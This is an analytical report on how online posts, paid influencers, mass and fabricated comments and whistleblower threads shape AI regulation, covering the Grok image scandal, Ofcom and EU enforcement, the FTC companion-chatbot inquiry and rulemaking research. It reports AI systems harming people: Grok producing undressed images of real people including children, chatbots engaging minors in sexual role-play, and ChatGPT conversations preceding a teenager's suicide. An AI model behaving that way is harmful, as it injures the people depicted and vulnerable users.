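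Writing in public still made some difference. Kokotajlo was not seeking publicity and revealed what he had given up only after a stranger on a forum asked him. After that, any reporter could quote him without first winning his trust. Altman's reply on X put OpenAI's promise on record, where former employees could hold the company to it. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Piper's description of the agreement on his blog, which brought the story back to the technical community, now backed by a document. The publicity seems to have influenced the company more than Congress. OpenAI changed its terms within a week of Piper's first report, when it was already in the news for losing its leading safety researchers.

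The best reading is that a small, well-connected group influenced Congress, and that posting in public let it act faster and left a record that others could cite. The wider argument among engineers and other users had much less effect, except that OpenAI did not want to lose them as an audience. A leaked document, a formal complaint and newspapers that senators' staff trusted mattered most to Congress.

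Members of a network like this can also bring its ideas into government by taking jobs there. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, left Google DeepMind around the same time to become research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Someone in his position brings colleagues, habits of thought and views on which arguments to take seriously. Officials who work with him may then learn what AI researchers are discussing without reading X or LessWrong. Governments usually hire such people for their research, though, so an appointment like his is weak evidence that online debate has influenced anyone.

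## How regulators use online posts

Senators can write to an AI company whenever they like, as some did to OpenAI in September 2026. A regulator can fine a company only if a law gives it jurisdiction over that company and that kind of service, and it needs evidence that a popular post may not contain. It must also keep a record of what it considered, what the company replied and why it decided as it did.

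### From a post to a case

Procedures differ between agencies, but the path from a post to a decision usually looks something like this:

1. Staff notice a possible problem, on a platform, in the news or through their own research.
2. Members of the public or campaign groups complain, or another authority refers the matter.
3. The agency asks the company to explain itself.
4. If the answers leave a serious question, the agency opens a formal investigation and can compel the company to produce information.
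5. The agency sends the company its provisional findings, considers the reply and makes a final decision.

Online posts matter most at the beginning, when an agency's staff are deciding whether to investigate. Once a case is open, the agency depends on evidence that outsiders rarely have, such as the company's risk assessments and moderation records.

Official complaint routes also bypass social media. Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, tells people who find harmful content to report it to the platform, and to report suspected child abuse images to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity. If someone posts a thread of evidence but sends it to no one, it will reach an official only if the official, or someone the official listens to, happens to see it.

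### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has an account on X that users can give instructions to. According to an AFP report that Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* carried in Romanian, complaints began after Grok gained an "edit image" button just before Christmas 2025. The button let users alter any picture on the platform, and some used it to undress people in real photographs, including children.

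Regulators usually have to find out whether a post about an AI company is true, but the Grok images were themselves posts, which anyone on X could look at and researchers could count. Computer Weekly reported on a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. In the study, 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

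Regulators and legislators then worked in parallel for most of 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 15 January | Ofcom reports that X says it has stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens its own investigation into X |
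| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator opens a case against X and xAI |
| March | The European Parliament proposes a ban on "nudification" systems |
| May | The Parliament and EU member states provisionally agree on the ban |
| 27 July | The law containing the ban comes into force |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation, which stays open |
| 2 December | The ban begins to apply |

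Ofcom has said that publicity prompted its case, but not what kind. Its announcement of the investigation referred to "deeply concerning reports". Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public page for the case, refers to "widespread reports" that led to it. A "report" could be a newspaper article, a user's complaint, the AI Forensics study or a post.

On 7 January, a member of the public asked for the records of Ofcom's urgent contact with X. In its reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom confirmed that the records existed but refused to release them, because the Communications Act 2003 forbids it to disclose information about a business that it obtained by using its online safety powers. That exemption is absolute, so Ofcom did not have to weigh it against the public interest. The records would show what Ofcom asked X, but might not show who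 had alerted Ofcom.

Public reports probably mattered a good deal here because Ofcom had few other ways to learn about the problem. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess risks before significantly changing their service. But they don't have to send Ofcom the assessment unless it asks, and staff who hadn't heard about the new button would have had no reason to ask.

After that, the case depended on the law and on Ofcom's own evidence. The duties Ofcom was checking X against were already in force, some since March 2025 and others since July. They include assessing the risk that users will see illegal content and removing that content quickly. In the week after it opened the case, Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* (2026) records a February notice that Ofcom researchers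 would test both using accounts and devices Ofcom controlled. This is the clearest sign in the case of a regulator studying a platform for itself, and it means Ofcom does not have to prove that someone else's screenshot is genuine.

Jurisdiction was a harder limit. The Act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. It applied to X because people who used Grok there were sharing images with other users. People could also make images in the separate Grok app, where they dealt only with the chatbot, and Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. Ofcom said that only the government and Parliament could extend its powers, so outrage on X could not have changed its conclusion.

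Ofcom reported in its October update that, after it engaged with xAI, the company blocked users of the separate app from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Ofcom could not have ordered this change under its reading of the Act. xAI later also restricted pornographic images for UK users. The bad publicity and the open case against X presumably made xAI more willing to act, though nobody outside the talks can tell how much each contributed.

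The investigation also found a fault that the January reports had not covered. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about protecting children from such content without making a finding, but continued the part about illegal content. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued the provisional decision that must come before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

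The Commission's public explanation is vaguer than Ofcom's. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised", without naming a source. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks they create. One of the Commission's questions is whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before introducing them, which the Commission can check in its own files. According to Vergnolle, X's risk reports never mentioned Grok.

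On 3 December 2026 she was still treating the case as undecided. This is not unusually slow, since an earlier case against X, which the Commission opened in December 2023, produced a €120 million fine two years later, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The Commission can act sooner by imposing interim measures if X fails to make meaningful changes, according to the longer announcement reprinted by IT-Online.

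### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

The ban on AI systems that undress people took no longer than a case under an existing law, even though a new law has to clear more hurdles, because it was added to a bill already in progress. The European Commission had proposed that bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, about a month before Grok's new button appeared. Its main purpose was to postpone parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and it had a deadline. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock* (2026), the EU published the finished law nine days before the first big set of duties on high-risk systems was due to start.

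According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Parliament's March position proposed adding the ban. This resembles Kingdon's policy window, except that the window had opened for an unrelated reason. If the images had appeared in September 2026, after the Omnibus became law, campaigners would have needed a different bill and might have waited years for one.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) reports that companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. They may not sell a system without reasonable safety measures to prevent this either. The ban also applies to deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system. The safety requirement matters most for AI companies because Grok is a general chatbot,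 and its maker could say that undressing people was not its purpose.

Legislators and officials justified the ban by the harm to victims. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through the Parliament, said that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women" and served to humiliate and degrade them (quoted in European Parliament's *AI Act*). When the ban took effect, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called such images a form of gender-based violence. Neither mentioned Grok in those remarks, but journalists linked the ban to it. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described the May agreement as following "global outrage" over the chatbot, and AFP wrote that the member states and the Parliament had used the Omnibus to ban the apps after the Grok case.

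Sexual deepfakes were already a known problem, and Ofcom had fined a nudification site for poor age checks before it opened the case against X. The January scandal involved a famous company and a very large number of images, and it came while a suitable bill was open for amendment. The publicity therefore probably explains when the EU acted, and the older argument about violence against women explains why it chose a ban. It is harder to say how much of the publicity was social-media debate, since victims, reporters, charities and politicians were all talking about the same images. Neither Ofcom's notices nor the lawmakers' statements suggest that engineers' discussion of Grok played any part.

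Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce the ones it had. The DSA already required X to deal with illegal images, and after more than ten months the Commission had not ruled on whether X had done so. A new ban is easier to announce than a finding that a particular company broke the law, and it may attract more credit than slow enforcement.

Enforcement of the ban has at least started quickly. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the first day, the Commission sent questions under the DSA to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about nudification apps on their services. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban itself, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For systems that the AI Office oversees, people can also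 submit evidence through a complaint tool, which lets victims reach officials without a viral post.

### The US inquiry into companion chatbots

News reports and a lawsuit seem to have mattered more in the United States when regulators began examining chatbots that act as friends or partners. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, voted 3–0 to order seven companies to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study that has no specific law-enforcement purpose.

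Two commissioners published their reasons. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2025) began with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. It cited the lawsuit against OpenAI over Raine's death, six news articles and the White House's plan for AI, but no social-media posts. The articles included a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of sexual role-play between chatbots and minors and a Reuters story about Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) also relied on press reports, and mentioned reports that companies' own employees might have warned them.

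The FTC issued its orders on 11 September, after the Raine lawsuit was filed on 26 August, but the idea for such a study was already circulating inside the agency. In the footnotes to her statement, Holyoak wrote that she had previously encouraged the agency to carry one out, and cited speeches from 22 April and 4 June. The April speech came four months before the lawsuit and four days before the earliest article cited in her statement. The lawsuit may still have brought the vote forward or made it unanimous.

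Footnotes also don't fully show what officials read. A commissioner has good reasons to cite *The New York Times* instead of a Reddit thread, even if her staff saw the thread first. The reporters may also have found their stories online. The senators' letters to OpenAI in 2024 had the same bias towards newspapers.

Still, posts would probably matter less here than in the Grok case, because a teenager's conversation with a chatbot is private. Regulators learn of it only if the user, a parent, a court or a journalist testing the product reveals it. When users post screenshots of such conversations, an agency can't easily tell whether they are genuine or how often the chatbot behaves that way. Raine's logs became part of a court case, where the company could challenge them. The seven companies hold the rest of the evidence, which is why the FTC ordered them to answer questions about testing,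 age limits and how they make money from engagement.

The orders were binding but accused no one of wrongdoing. Meador wrote that the agency should not hesitate to act if the facts showed a violation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that FTC staff often need years to collect the answers to such orders and publish a report.

### Whether a post counts as a comment

Agencies also write rules, and in the United States the public has its strongest legal claim to an answer during that process. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. Courts have required agencies to show that they responded to any comment that raised a significant issue. An engineer who spots a fault in a proposed definition of an AI developer can therefore force the agency to address it, as long as the point is in the rulemaking record.

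For years, agencies were unsure whether social-media posts belonged in the rulemaking record, and whether contributions to a blog or Facebook discussion were "comments" that they had to review and answer. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed this in Recommendation 2013-5, *Social Media in Rulemaking*. It advised any agency that hosts such a discussion to decide in advance whether to put every contribution in the record or none, and to tell the public. An agency that leaves them out should post clear warnings and show people how to file an official comment.

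That advice covers only discussions that an agency sponsors. It does not oblige agencies to look for arguments on X or Hacker News, so someone who posts a good thread there has little reason to expect a reply. They can easily copy the argument into an official comment before the deadline.

ACUS thought social media was more promising before an agency publishes a proposal, when the Act's restrictions don't apply and officials are still trying to understand a problem. Officials can then ask open questions and gather what ACUS called "dispersed knowledge". Posts that influence a rule at this stage may not appear in the final record, so counting citations would understate their effect. But ACUS was cautious about the quality of online discussion, and warned that voting and ranking tools could lead people to think rulemaking is a referendum.

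ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) recommends software that groups identical comments, and lets an agency display one example as long as its reported total includes the copies. It treats comments filed under other people's names as potentially criminal. Campaigners care most about whether 100,000 copies of a letter should weigh more than one, and ACUS deliberately took no position on that.

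### Form letters and technical comments

Mass comment campaigns are the usual way to turn online support into comments that an agency has to file. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the best data on these campaigns, because it labels them in its online records. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examines 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules. A working-paper version by Balla and colleagues compares the campaigns with 417 comments from companies and organisations. Those comments tend to contain legal, economic or scientific detail.

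Researchers measured how the EPA handled a comment by counting how often the agency's published responses mentioned it. Some of the 22 rules in the study had no usable response document, which left 409 form-letter campaigns and 311 organisations' comments for this test. The EPA mentioned 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' comments, but it mentioned the average campaign 3 times and the average organisation's comment 14 times. After the researchers controlled for length, sponsor and type of rule, the figures were 3 and 11.

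The researchers compared comments with outcomes on five features of each rule, such as how many facilities it covered, how strict its limits were and when companies had to comply. A comment's score is the share of the features it addressed that changed in the direction it asked for. For example, if an industry association asks for looser limits and a later deadline, and the final rule loosens the limits but keeps the deadline, its comment scores 0.5. Because form letters are short and general, the researchers counted a letter's overall demand for a stricter or weaker rule as a request on each of the first three features.

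| | Campaigns | Organisations' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the EPA's responses | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average consistency with the final rule | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The difference in consistency is the weakest of these results, as it was statistically significant in only two of three regression models. Regulated companies and their associations wrote 81% of the organisations' comments, whereas groups that wanted strict rules, such as environmentalists, ran 68% of the campaigns. The gap may therefore reflect who was asking rather than the kind of comment they sent. A match between what commenters asked for and what the EPA did also does not show influence, because the EPA might have made the same change without hearing from anyone. Balla and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that campaigns got a procedural response and that there was little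 sign of a substantive one.

Making a form letter longer would not have helped much. By one estimate, the EPA would mention a 190-word letter about twice and a 1,273-word letter about four times.

Officials who already want a rule can still use the number of supportive comments to argue for it. In 2015 the EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that 87.1% of more than a million comments supported her agency's proposed rule on which waters federal law protects. Campaigns had produced about 90% of the comments. The final rule agreed with most of them, but the EPA had proposed the rule before receiving them.

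In the best-known counterexample, the Federal Communications Commission proposed in 2014 to let internet providers sell faster access, then changed course after a flood of objections. Some researchers think it gave in to the campaigns against the proposal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that in the final rule the agency merely acknowledged "the views of nearly 4 million commenters" and answered no specific comments. Both may be true, since an agency can yield to political pressure without finding anything in the comments to discuss.

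Mass comments also come largely from a small number of organisations. *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking* used plagiarism-detection methods to match comments to campaigns, and found that 100 organisations had mobilised more than 80% of the 48 million comments on the government's rulemaking website. Eighty-seven of those organisations lobbied in coalitions with one another.

Agencies seem more likely to act on comments that ask for smaller changes. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment only asked for clearer wording, and significantly less often when it asked for a change of policy. An engineer who shows that a definition is ambiguous is making the kind of request agencies grant most readily, and doesn't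 need a large following to make it.

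## Paid, fake and unrepresentative posts

An aide who judges public opinion by counting posts or comments can be misled, because the people posting may think differently from those who don't post, may be paid, or may not exist. Pollsters, reporters and a state attorney general have documented these problems well, but they have much weaker evidence that these problems changed any government decision.

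### Posters and the public

The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. To use invented rates, if 10% of the adults who want faster AI posted about it and 1% of everyone else did, then out of 10,000 adults, 64 who think AI is moving too fast would post, along with 27 who are content with the pace and 80 who want more speed. An aide who read the posts of all 171 would think that nearly half the country wanted faster AI, and reading more posts from the same people wouldn't correct that impression.

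Nobody knows the real rates, and the bias probably depends on the site. The #AI tweets in Schiff's study leaned heavily towards innovation, so that hashtag would make the public look keener on AI than it is. LessWrong would have the opposite effect, since many of its users have feared advanced AI for years.

People who know AI well seem to view it differently from other people. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline*, a survey from February and March 2026, 34% of heavy users took a negative view of AI, against 46% of people who didn't use it. But heavy users were still more often negative than positive, and they made up about four in ten respondents, so they don't represent engineers well. Engineers who argue about AI companies in public may differ more from the average voter than heavy users do.

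The public also ranks its worries differently from AI researchers. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and only about half said it of promoting innovation. Respondents could call everything important, so the poll may overstate support for the researchers' concerns. When a poll for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank that trains some congressional staff, made voters choose, they leaned towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control as the bigger worry. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked the risk to human existence lowest, after jobs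 and human relationships.

People who say AI is developing "too fast" also do not necessarily want to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely, and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. This finding is relevant to groups such as Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier AI development. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign in the first week of December.

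Polls can also be hard to compare. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, from February 2026, puts the share who hold that view at 63%, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, and the AP-NORC figures leave almost no room for such people. If the unsure respondents are excluded, Pew's figure rises to 75%. The two polls therefore don't show that opinion stood still between February and September.

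The larger problem for a legislator is that these figures are national. The CBS sample averages fewer than five people per House district. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that the senior aides they surveyed misjudged their constituents' views even on gun sales, which pollsters have asked about for decades. On AI, an aide's only evidence of opinion in her own district may be the messages her office receives and the posts in her social-media feed.

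### Paid creators

Groups on both sides of the argument over AI rules now pay creators for posts, but these creators are a small part of a much larger effort. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections but must name their donors, which dark-money groups don't have to do.

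The main industry sponsor is Build American AI, a dark-money offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes its purpose as advertising for federal rather than state regulation. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* uses Google and Meta records to work out what the group spent on advertising. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarises a WIRED investigation and describes the group's offers to creators. On the side that wants stricter rules, *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reports an advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. The Inquirer covers payments to creators by FLI and by ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far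 more capable than people.

| Sponsor | What the money bought | Reported sum | Did viewers learn who paid? | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | Sign-up ads | $500,000–600,000 | Yes | 10–12 million views, at least 500,000 sign-ups |
| Build American AI | Videos by lifestyle creators | Offers of $5,000 per TikTok video | Not at first, in the one post described | 1.4 million followers for that creator |
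| Unidentified clients of the marketing firm Urban Legend | Posts by more than 80 accounts on X | Unknown | Rarely | 14 million followers among accounts that backed chip exports |
| FLI | "Protect What's Human" ads | $8 million | FLI announced the campaign itself | Not reported |
| FLI | 30 media projects | $100,000 a month planned | Not reported | Not reported |
| ControlAI | Sponsored YouTube videos | Not reported | Not reported | 1.6 and 1.8 million views for two videos |

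Build American AI calls its 500,000 sign-ups "grassroots" advocates. It paid about a dollar for each sign-up, and a name on the list proves only that someone filled in a form after seeing an ad. Some of the ads said Congress "must act now", which could easily have attracted people who wanted more regulation than the group does. Transformer compares the list to one built by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which let politicians talk about "crypto voters" instead of a few rich donors. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, dismisses the list as "vaporware". His own group says it is fighting "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

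The Urban Legend row rests on Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, for which Philip Dowdell traced shortened links in posts on X. The links passed through an intermediate address that recorded which creator had sent the reader, and many of the pages they led to carried a tag naming Urban Legend as the source of the visit. According to an archived copy of its terms, the firm pays creators for "conversions", such as clicks or sign-ups. Dowdell found more than 8,000 such posts, mostly unrelated to AI, and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the AI campaigns attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or opposed regulation. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI.

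This method identifies the middleman but not the client. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor, but most named no sponsor. Cybernews' *80+ influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* reports no conclusive evidence linking Nvidia to the campaigns. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Some accounts may have gone beyond undisclosed advertising. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* links Leading the Future to invented personas on X, including a meme page called "Doomers are dumb" and "Jonathan Doomer", who supposedly quit his job to warn people about AI. The two accounts began posting about AI on the same day and argued with each other, so anyone counting opinions would have recorded one on each side.

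Nobody has documented undisclosed posting on this scale for the groups that want stricter rules. But the people who have looked hardest are critics of the industry, such as Model Republic, which belongs to the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog. There are signs of similar practices among groups that want stricter rules. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary, recounts how the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder turned down an offer to warn that AI would kill everyone. The agency wouldn't name its client, and had already written the script and chosen the papers to cite. Huxiu also reports that the firm running FLI's campaign recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to appear in it. Donors are hard to identify too. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million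 from unnamed donors to super PACs.

Both sides pay to reach other people's audiences because their own are small. ControlAI's own videos drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. There may also be a political reason. In ControlAI's funding plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that governments ignore a demand when it comes only from a small faction, so pressure has to seem to come from many places. They mean that awareness should actually spread through society, but legislators can have trouble telling paid creators from worried citizens.

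### What the money has achieved

Sponsors mostly measure viewing. *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, by Marcus Abramovitch and a colleague, estimates that good YouTube channels about AI safety earn 150 to 300 minutes of viewing per dollar, weighted for the quality of the audience and the message, while paying to promote an existing video earns about 8 unweighted minutes. A creator whom they rated badly replied that his viewing figures were wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the estimates were right, viewing time doesn't measure whether viewers vote or write to policymakers, or whether a video is accurate. Drew Spartz, who runs one of the channels, told an audience that a video about an Anthropic experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and then it drew 10 million views.

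The closest thing to a measured effect on politicians comes from ControlAI's campaign in Britain, where 125 members of the UK's parliaments signed its statement in 16 months. In a comparison with eight other campaigns, lgonza and co-authors attribute only about 5 to 10 of those signatures to more than 10,000 emails from the group's UK subscribers, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Briefings were much more effective, with about half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signing after one. The estimate is informal, and the co-authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI, so they have a motive to praise the campaign as a whole but no obvious motive to play down its emails.

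The industry had little need to send emails because it met ministers often. According to the same comparison, ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Fabricated comments

The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which made internet providers treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general, Letitia James, later found that about 18 million of the comments were fake, The Daily Beast reported in 2021. A 19-year-old college student had submitted 7.7 million of them using automated software and invented identities.

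Another 8.5 million comments came from a campaign by the broadband industry. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that a coalition called Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for them, or about 49 cents each. It hired firms to win over real people with gift cards and prizes, but most of the firms made up the responses. ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* reports that some firms copied the names of people who had registered for something else, one took names and addresses from a data breach, and one used a program to write over a million comments. beSpacific's *Fake Comments* quotes the attorney general's example of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York. Someone submitted a comment in his name seven years after he died.

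The manipulation is not in doubt, but its effect is less certain. The attorney general's report, as quoted by Common Dreams (2021), says that many of the comments gave "cover" for the repeal. The word implies that the FCC already intended the repeal, which it had proposed before Langsam's comment came in.

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's regional air-quality agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 comments opposing the fees came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The agency normally gets a handful of comments on any item. Its cybersecurity team wrote to a small sample of the commenters. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the message sent in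 their name.

Three out of five is alarming, but even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised comments among the other 20,000 could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that the three might have forgotten. He also said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, and that his company had contacted more than half a million people, which would mean about 4% responded.

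Accounts of the emails' effect also conflict. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Wilkins reports in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that the consultant who ran the campaign told a trade publication CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference", but that was a sponsored interview and he was advertising his own work. Nearly 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and one board member cited the cost to households to explain her vote. The rules would have passed if two of the seven opponents had voted the other way, so the emails could have been decisive, though no board member has said they were.

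An opinion piece in the same newspaper, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), describes a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 10 residents denied sending emails opposing clean-air rules. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the group behind the emails claimed victory after regulators' staff recommended a delay. None of these campaigns concerned an AI company, but the same method could be used on issues other than gas heaters.

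### What cheap AI text changes

In 2017, a single student could already file millions of comments, and AI now makes it cheap to word each one differently. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier pointed out that investigators had caught the net neutrality fraud because it was crude, and warned that AI would produce comments that looked genuine. ACUS recommends that agencies use software that groups identical letters, but this software does not catch 20,000 letters that make the same argument in different sentences. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million words, 20,000 letters of 300 words each would cost $60 to generate.

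In Balla and colleagues' study, comments with legal or technical detail tended to get more attention from the EPA. AI could now also help a campaign add such detail to thousands of comments.

Fake comments written with AI still need names. Fraudsters in 2017 stole names or made them up, and in the recent Californian cases the names belonged to real residents. Checking identities is therefore a better defence than trying to detect AI writing, which many honest people now use for their letters.

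### How officials respond

The Southern California agency noticed the flood of messages before the press did. Its spokeswoman said staff knew that some might be AI-generated but had no clear rule for excluding them, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결*. In North Carolina, where a campaign for a gas pipeline also used CiviClick, elected officials contacted a few of the supposed senders, and some said they had sent nothing. Such checks take little effort but usually cover too few people to be conclusive.

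TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that an Irish appeals body now takes appeals only through its website or by post, after receiving long AI-written submissions full of mistakes and irrelevant references. In internal emails, officials acknowledged that people could paste AI text into the web form too. One worried about people who were not "tech savvy", and another said the form would at least make the real argument quicker to find. The €50 fee for each appeal probably deters automated floods better than any form. The office said it had no evidence of automated appeals.

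Officials could instead give less weight to everything that arrives online. The local policymakers in Chen and colleagues' experiment were already inclined to do this before AI made fakes cheap to produce, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment since. Giving online messages even less weight would protect an office from paid creators and fake constituents, but it would also make the office more likely to overlook genuine constituents, including an engineer with a fault to report.

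Selective discounting may be more common, because evidence of funding gives officials a reason to ignore people they already disagree with. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' negative feelings about the technology. Groups that fear AI do spend millions on persuasion, but Model Republic connects some of the undisclosed pro-industry campaigns to a group linked to Sacks himself. Paid posts also can't change who is included in a random sample of adults, and about half of the Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness in AI, told the Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the field, so that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it.

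Another option is to ask for evidence, whose value does not depend on how many accounts submit it. Noveck told Congress about Peer-to-Patent, which asked the public for earlier inventions that might show that a patent application was not new. A thousand accounts citing the same document would have been no more useful than one. By contrast, the UK's Cabinet Office estimates that an ordinary consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months, or about 19 responses per analyst per working day. Asking for evidence does not spare staff all of that work, because AI also makes it easy to send irrelevant references, as the Irish office found.

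## The September 2026 resignation thread and Congress

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because, he said, AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He gave up his shares in the company. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for action on AI. This is the strongest recent case for the influence of a single post on legislators, but the thread's effect is hard to judge because most of the bills they asked for already existed and there were several other alarming pieces of news that week.

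### How the warning spread

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread of six points, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He also wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Common Dreams, he thought Anthropic's safety work was earnest but no longer believed any company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

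Colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him the same night. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said senior employees were generally the most worried. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger's reply made the warning "vastly more explosive". That is plausible, since a warning is harder to dismiss as a private grievance when it comes from a team leader who is staying. Some readers instead saw the reply as fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks from selling shares to the public.

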